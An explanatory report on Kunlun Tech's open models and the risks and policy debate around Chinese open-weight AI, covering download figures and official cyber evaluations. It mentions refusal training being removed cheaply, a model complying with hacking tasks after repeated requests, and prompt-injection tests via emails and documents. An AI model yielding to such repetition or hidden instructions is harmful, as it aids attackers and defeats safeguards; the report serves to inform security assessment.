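Kunlun released the first models in September 2024, along with a dataset of about 80,000 pairs. In *Skywork-Reward-V2*, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) used a revised version of that dataset as the seed for a much larger one. They gathered 40 million pairs, mainly from more than 40 public sources, and filtered them in two stages.

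In the first stage, people checked a small set of pairs. They could use search engines and AI assistants, but had to make the final judgement themselves. Language models then labelled more pairs, using similar human-checked examples as a guide. The researchers trained a reward model on the results and collected more pairs like the ones it got wrong. After eight rounds they had about a million pairs.

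The second stage was automatic. The best reward model from the first stage checked the remaining pairs, and language models relabelled those where its prediction differed from the original label. A second reward model, trained only on human-checked pairs, helped filter the pairs. This left 26 million pairs.

The human work made a large difference. In an early trial, filtering by language models alone raised the average benchmark score by only 0.1 points. In a separate trial, checking by people who followed the full procedure raised it by 3.2 points, compared with 0.4 points when people saw only the conversation and the two answers.

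The best standard model in the series, based on Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters, averaged 85.8% across seven benchmarks, compared with 73.8% for the previous best open model, which was almost nine times as large. Kunlun's version based on Qwen3-8B averaged 79.3%, so Llama was the better starting point here. OpenAI's o3-mini, at its highest setting, beat the best standard Kunlun model 86.2% to 80.0% on JudgeBench, a benchmark of difficult comparisons.

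These are Kunlun's own results from July 2025. In its April 2026 annual report, Kunlun Tech claimed that the series had long held first place on RewardBench, the best-known of the seven benchmarks, but the series' current rank is unconfirmed. First place may not mean much, because Liu and colleagues found that when models improved from about 80% to over 90% on RewardBench, they often did no better on other tests.

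The same researchers provide the best evidence of adoption. They found that 16 of the top 20 models on RewardBench either used the same base model, directly or indirectly, or had very similar training data. They identified the base model as Kunlun's first Skywork-Reward release, and took the overlap as a sign that progress had stalled since September 2024. It also suggests that many people working on open reward models started from Kunlun's weights or from data like Kunlun's. However, the count comes from Kunlun's own staff. It also doesn't separate models that used Kunlun's weights from those that only had similar data, so the number that used the weights could be well below 16.

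### Solaris

*Solaris* (Savva, Michel and colleagues, 2026), a multiplayer world model based on Matrix-Game 2.0, is another case of outside adoption. It is designed to generate what two Minecraft players see at the same time, which is harder than generating one view because a block placed by one player must also appear in the other's view.

Kunlun had already trained Matrix-Game 2.0 on several games, including Minecraft. The New York University group extended the model's controls to all Minecraft actions and added a component that exchanges information between the two players' views. They left the rest of Kunlun's design within each network block unchanged. They then trained the new model on 12.64 million frames of gameplay they had collected with automated players.

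In its annual report, Kunlun calls Solaris the world's first multiplayer video world model. Savva and colleagues made a narrower claim because they knew of an earlier one, Multiverse, which simulates a single track in a racing game. Solaris still shows that Kunlun's weights were useful to a university group that might not have had the resources to train a similar model from scratch.

### What the download figures measure

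Kunlun's annual report puts total downloads of the SkyReels models on Hugging Face at about 300,000. The reward models appear to have been downloaded more often. In a July press release, Skywork (2025) reported more than 750,000 downloads over nine months for the models and their datasets combined.

Recent download counts for individual models are much lower. In mid-March 2026, Skywork's Hugging Face page showed 1,370 downloads for the SkyReels-V3 model that animates a figure from audio, 142 for the one that works from reference images, and 71 for UniPic3. Hugging Face normally counts downloads over about the past month, so these numbers can't be compared directly with the totals. The page displayed only ten of Kunlun's 81 models, none of them a reward model. Among the datasets it displayed, the revised 80,000-pair preference set had the most downloads, at 724, about a year and a half after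 the series began.

Chinese models as a whole have far more downloads. People's Daily's *China's homegrown large models power the global open-source ecosystem* (2026) cites China's industry ministry for a figure of more than 10 billion worldwide. Hugging Face (2026) reports that Chinese models accounted for 41% of downloads on its site. That share covers February 2025 to February 2026, when American models accounted for 36.5%, according to daily.dev's *China is winning the open source AI race*.

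| Figure | Date | Source | What it covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 82 models, 14 datasets | April 2026 | Kunlun Tech | Kunlun's uploads since 2023 |
| About 300,000 downloads | April 2026 | Kunlun Tech | All SkyReels models |
| Over 750,000 downloads | July 2025 | Skywork | Reward models and their datasets |
| Over 10 billion downloads | November 2026 | People's Daily | Chinese open models |
| 41% of downloads | Year to February 2026 | Hugging Face | Chinese models on Hugging Face |

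Kunlun's two totals add up to roughly 0.01% of the ministry's 10 billion. This gives a sense of scale but is not a market share, because the dates differ, Kunlun's figures include video models and datasets, and the ministry's total may include downloads from sites other than Hugging Face.

Estimates of the Chinese share also depend heavily on the method. The Decoder's *China wins the open model race* reported a share of just over 44% in a study of popular new models. Another Decoder article covered a Stanford analysis that put the share at 17.1% between August 2024 and August 2025, slightly ahead of the American share of 15.8%.

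None of these figures is a count of people. According to Hugging Face's *Models Download Stats*, the site counts every request for certain files in a model's folder, including requests only for information about a file. A server that fetches the same model each time it restarts can therefore add many downloads, and Hugging Face does not remove a user's repeat downloads from its standard figures. For datasets, according to Hugging Face's *Datasets Download Stats*, the site counts all files sent to one IP address within five minutes as a single download. Skywork's figure of 750,000 therefore combines two kinds of count, one for models and one for datasets.

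Download counts can also understate use. A company may download a model once and serve it to thousands of customers, and the count on Kunlun's page doesn't include downloads of altered copies from other accounts or websites.

Most models on Hugging Face get few downloads. The AI Wire's *Hugging Face Hub analysis* (2026) reported that 1.5% of the site's repositories received 99.2% of downloads and models with fewer than 1 billion parameters accounted for 83% of all downloads to date. The SkyReels-V3 models have 14 to 19 billion parameters and need powerful graphics cards, so even a successful video model of that size would probably get far fewer downloads than a small language model that runs on a laptop.

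## What risks and benefits do Chinese open-weight releases bring?

The dispute over Chinese open weights is mostly about large language models from companies such as DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Z.ai (formerly Zhipu AI). Government institutes in three countries have tested some of these models for hacking ability. Kunlun's models are smaller, and many generate video or score text, so the main security worries apply to them only weakly. Impersonation is a bigger concern for Kunlun because several of its video models specialise in human faces and movement.

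### Why open weights worry security officials

A company that offers a model through an API can watch for misuse, ban users and repair weak safeguards. It permanently loses those options for any copy that others download, according to *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* by Britain's AI Security Institute. The developer can still train the model to refuse harmful requests, but people who have the weights can often undo that training. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026), in a joint report with the House's China committee, estimated that this would cost a few thousand dollars in computing power for Z.ai's latest model. Some users publish variants of open models with the refusals already removed.

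AISI rarely encountered refusals in its own tests. DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused a hacking task, but complied after the testers repeated the request a few times.

Open models trail the best closed ones, which gives defenders some time to prepare. In May 2026, the research group Epoch AI found that the most capable open models had lagged the best closed models by an average of four months since January.

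The gap in hacking ability is wider. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* estimated it at six to seven months as of 16 October, when Z.ai's GLM-5.3 was the strongest open model. Using different tests, AISI had found a gap of four to seven months in the summer, down from six to ten through most of 2025.

### What official tests found

Three official evaluations used ExploitBench, a set of 41 known flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. The model must write code to exploit each flaw, and its score depends on how far the attack gets. The highest level includes arbitrary code execution, which lets an attacker run any program they choose.

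The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) published the first of these evaluations, *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), in July. Two weeks later, CAISI and the British institute, UK AISI, published the results of a joint test, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). Japan's AI Safety Institute tested GLM-5.3 in October, according to 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026).

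| Tester | Chinese model | ExploitBench score | Other scores from the same tester |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI | GLM-5.2 | 21% | Opus 4.8: 38%; GPT-5.5: 41%; Mythos Preview: 57% |
| UK AISI and CAISI | Kimi K3 | 32% | GLM-5.2: 24% |
| Japan's institute | GLM-5.3 | 52% | GLM-5.2: 21%; Opus 4.8: 33% |

Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Mythos Preview are closed American models. CAISI tested them with some safeguards switched off, so an ordinary customer would get less help from them than CAISI did. The testers also used different settings, so comparisons between rows are rough.

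In the Japanese institute's first attempt, GLM-5.3 scored 4% because it never submitted code to the scoring tool in 32 of the 41 tasks. Its score rose to 52% after the testers changed three settings that govern how the model receives and uses its earlier reasoning. It reached the highest level on eight tasks, compared with one for Opus 4.8 and none for GLM-5.2. The 41 tasks cost about $680 in total.

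The test ran V8 alone, without the browser's other defences, and the model may have seen solutions to the known flaws in training, so these results do not show that GLM-5.3 can break into an ordinary computer through Chrome. But Epoch AI reported on 29 October that, in a more realistic test, GLM-5.3 turned public Firefox security fixes that users had not yet received into working one-click attacks on six releases. Each cost roughly $1,000.

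UK AISI and CAISI also had Kimi K3 attack a simulated company network of about 20 machines with no active defenders. The full attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. Kimi K3 completed it in one of ten attempts and reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and step 28.5 for the best American models. In a private firm's tests, GLM-5.3 completed three of 13 multi-stage attacks at least once, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026).

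The evidence on safeguards is mixed. GLM-5.2 refused most of CAISI's 30 openly malicious requests, but none of ten exploit-writing tasks that did not state a harmful purpose. It answered sensitive biology questions more often than the American models but less often than other Chinese ones. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reported that GLM-5.2 did worse in tests by the non-profit SaferAI, refusing none of the hacking and biology tasks. CAISI also tried publicly known attacks that hide instructions in emails, calendar entries or documents, and none of them hijacked GLM-5.2.

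The House Homeland Security Committee cites public reports that an attacker broke into several large South Korean financial institutions in September and October 2026 using a Chinese open-source hacking tool that ran on a DeepSeek model. If the reports are right, criminals already use such models, though the attacker might have succeeded with other tools.

### Censorship, hidden behaviour and distillation

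In 2025 CAISI found security shortcomings and censorship in DeepSeek's models, according to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*. Censorship learned in training stays in the weights when a foreign company runs the model on its own computers. The company can try to remove it through further training, but must notice it first. The House committees also worry that ordinary tests may miss differences in how Chinese models behave.

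Their other complaint is distillation, or training on another model's outputs. They report that federal investigators found major Chinese developers using proxy networks and fraudulent accounts to collect answers from American models. When the committees opened their inquiry in April 2026, the House Homeland Security Committee's *Chairmen Garbarino, Moolenaar Announce Joint Investigation into National Security Risks* (2026) listed DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot AI and MiniMax as examples of companies whose models raised concern.

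Distillation is common and often legitimate, and the objection is to how some companies allegedly obtained other models' outputs. Kunlun has also used other companies' model outputs, including some from American models in the training data for Skywork-SWE-32B. Skywork has published datasets with names such as "Nano-banana-150k" and "unipic_seedream_4images", which probably refer to image models from Google and ByteDance. None of this is evidence that Kunlun used fake accounts, and it is unconfirmed whether the company followed the providers' terms.

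### The case for openness

Open weights let outsiders examine a model without the developer's cooperation. CAISI, for example, downloaded GLM-5.2 from Hugging Face and tested it on its own servers. But the weights alone reveal little about the training data. Stanford computer scientist James Landay warned in Scientific American's *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* that users might not know what is in such a model or whether it would "phone home" with their data.

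Model weights are only numbers and cannot send data by themselves, so the risk of data leaks comes mainly from the software around them and from agents with internet access. A hospital can run a model on computers with no outside connection to keep patient records private. *Beyond DeepSeek* (Meinhardt, Nong and colleagues, 2025) describes this control over data and the freedom to adapt the model as a major attraction. For many users, these benefits outweigh a small advantage in performance.

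Open models are also cheap, which helps both small businesses and criminals. AISI estimated that one long run on its simulated network cost about $85 with Anthropic's Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, although V4-Pro did not get as far.

Beijing presents open models as a benefit to poorer countries. In July 2026, 29 countries became founding members of a new World AI Cooperation Organization in Shanghai (Cheung and Wang, 2026, *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models*). The offer may also extend China's influence. Zhang Huibin, a Chinese legal scholar quoted by Cheung and Wang, expects countries that take the models to accept Chinese technical standards with them. Hardware is also an obstacle, because Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters and most users would have to rent access to it from a cloud provider. Small models like Kunlun's language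 models are easier to run locally.

Another argument for open weights is that they stop a few companies from deciding who can use advanced AI. Moonshot ran short of computing capacity within days of launching Kimi K3 and stopped taking new subscribers. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told Scientific American that publishing the weights would let other companies serve the model on their own hardware. Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, argued that a world dominated by open weights could become a "dystopian hellscape". OpenAI sells access to closed models, but the security evidence is a serious argument for his side. Open weights also do more to spread control over how a model is used than over how it is developed, since few organisations can afford to train a model the size of Kimi K3.

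The House committees warn of dependence on Chinese models. They compare the models to Huawei's network equipment, which American carriers bought because it was cheap and later had to remove at public expense. They add that some new licences require large users to negotiate separate agreements and that Beijing has reportedly considered restricting foreign access to the country's best models. Security officials worry that released models cannot be recalled, but this partly protects users from such restrictions, because they can keep using the copies they have even though they may not get later versions.

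### Marginal risk and Kunlun's models

Marginal risk is the harm a release makes possible beyond what existing models and tools already allow:

marginal risk = expected harm with the release − expected harm without it

A model that helps with hacking adds little risk if an equally good one is already free. A senior engineer at Zhipu made a related argument to Cheung and Wang, saying that few people have the computing power to run the largest models at a threatening scale, and that the United States, which does, already has better ones. This argument is weak when applied to crime, since a single attack can be cheap and criminals can rent hardware.

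CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, argues for judging Chinese systems by what they can do, not just by how far behind they are. One reason to take this view seriously is that each release becomes part of the baseline for the next, so releases that each add little can together make a large difference. Marginal risk, the risk a release adds beyond what is already available, is therefore more useful for judging one model from a company like Kunlun than for judging Chinese open weights as a whole.

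No outside body is known to have measured the marginal risk of Kunlun's models, so the following assessments are inferences from what the models do.

Kunlun's small language models probably add little dangerous capability. Skywork-SWE-32B solved 38% of the software problems in SWE-bench Verified, while CAISI measured 75% for GLM-5.2, which is also free. Someone who wanted help writing attack code would have little reason to choose Skywork-SWE-32B. It needs much less hardware than GLM-5.2, but so does the Qwen model it is based on.

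The video models carry more risk. SkyReels-A1 and the audio-driven SkyReels-V3 model can animate a picture of a person. With a photograph and a cloned voice, a fraudster could make a relative or an executive appear to ask for money. Commercial services offer similar features, but they can screen requests and keep records that help the police, safeguards that a local copy lacks. Free face-animation tools existed before SkyReels, so the added risk depends on how much more convincing or easier to use Kunlun's models are, which is unknown. Their download numbers are modest, so their effect has probably been limited so far.

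Reward models have clearer benefits for safety. Researchers can use them to study how training rewards shape a model's behaviour and to find cases where bad answers score highly. A malicious developer could reverse the score and train a model to prefer the answers that Kunlun's reward model rates worst. But that takes more work than training a model on harmful examples, so the marginal risk is probably small. The Matrix-Game models have no obvious use in serious crime.

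It is unconfirmed whether Kunlun tested its video models for impersonation or other misuse before releasing them. Skywork's Hugging Face page sorts its models by capability, and none of the ten datasets displayed there in March 2026 had a name that suggested a safety test, though the individual model cards or technical reports may contain such tests. Kunlun did evaluate its reward models on RewardBench, which partly tests whether a model prefers a refusal to a harmful answer. The benchmark measures how well a reward model judges other models' answers, so the results provide little evidence about how people might misuse the reward model itself. Larger companies also leave gaps in their safety reporting, and Z.ai reported no results from safeguard tests for GLM-5.2, according to CAISI.

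### Beijing's support and its limits

Cheung and Wang argue that open weights help China compensate for a shortage of computing power. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, told investors in May 2026 that China had only 5% of the computing power of the United States. Foreign developers can improve open models on their own hardware, and Chinese chipmakers can adapt their products to them. Chinese banks, government offices and the military can also run the models offline, without depending on a foreign supplier.

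Support for openness may not extend to every model. At a roundtable held by a division of China's Supreme People's Court in May, Chen Bing of Nankai University proposed three levels of control: developers would file basic models with regulators, frontier models would face a security assessment and export controls, and models that bear on national security would generally have to stay closed. Another scholar, Huang Li, wants a list of models that nobody may publish, including any that could help people make biological or chemical weapons or find weaknesses in computer systems.

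Other Chinese legal scholars have proposed regulating open models by level of risk. A team at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences has drafted a model law on AI, but it has no legal force. The Commerce Ministry has met with Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu about limits on the most advanced models. As of August, none of this had become legislation.

In August 2026, Z.ai voluntarily held back the GLM-5.3 weights for two weeks to test and strengthen its safeguards, Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported. A researcher at Concordia AI, a Beijing safety consultancy, knew of no earlier case in which a Chinese developer had publicly given safety as the reason for such a delay, according to *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Anthropic’s Mythos 5 in Cyber Defence* (2026). Z.ai said it had trained the model to reject malicious tasks and added systems to screen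 requests and monitor the model's work. Only the training is part of the weights, so people who run their own copy can leave out the screening and monitoring.

### The American dispute after Kimi K3

Moonshot launched Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and published its weights on 27 July. Ball wrote that he was surprised Beijing still allowed the open release of such a capable model. Feng (2026) reports in *Moonshot's Kimi K3 triggers debate over US bans* that the launch set off a debate in Silicon Valley about banning Chinese open models. Cheung and Wang also note proposals to label models by country of origin.

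The official tests gave only modest support for banning Kimi K3. The model did not achieve arbitrary code execution on any of the 41 ExploitBench tasks, while the best American models did so on about 20. GLM-5.3, released a month later, made the security argument for a ban much stronger. Even so, a ban could keep the models out of American companies but not away from foreign hackers.

Washington has so far chosen narrower measures. In September, *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (The Star, 2026) reported on a bill to promote American open models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones. *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) reported that by mid-October the government had not put Chinese open-weight developers on its trade blacklist over distillation. Zhou described a mix of government purchasing bans, support for American competitors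 and technical defences by American companies. Anthropic, for example, restricted users' ability to edit earlier parts of a conversation, which makes it harder to extract the model's reasoning.

On 16 November the Commerce Department issued a rule to stop Chinese AI companies from using advanced American chips remotely (Select Committee on the CCP, *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting*, 2026). The rule restricts chip sales to third-party data centres in countries under an American arms embargo and requires licences for five more countries (Johnson, *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, 2026). It could slow the development of future models, but it does not affect weights that are already public.

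### Which measures would reach Kunlun?

The chip rule could directly affect Kunlun, which has trained models on Nvidia chips. If Kunlun rents computing power abroad, which is unconfirmed, it may have to pay more or move to Chinese chips. American labels or purchasing bans based on country of origin would apply to small Chinese developers like Kunlun as well as large ones. They would probably cost Kunlun little, since it earns most of its money from entertainment, not from selling AI to governments.

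Under Chen's proposal, Kunlun's language models would probably need only a filing. Huang's list of dangers is limited to weapons and computer attacks, so it would probably not cover Kunlun's video models. A rule aimed at the most capable models could therefore miss the Kunlun releases with the clearest potential for abuse.

Kunlun is more exposed to restrictions on other developers. It collected examples from American models for Skywork-SWE-32B, and defences against distillation could make this harder. If Beijing limited what Alibaba and DeepSeek may publish, Kunlun could lose access to the newest weights on which to build its own language models. Alibaba already keeps one of its strongest models, Qwen 3 Max, closed for commercial reasons.
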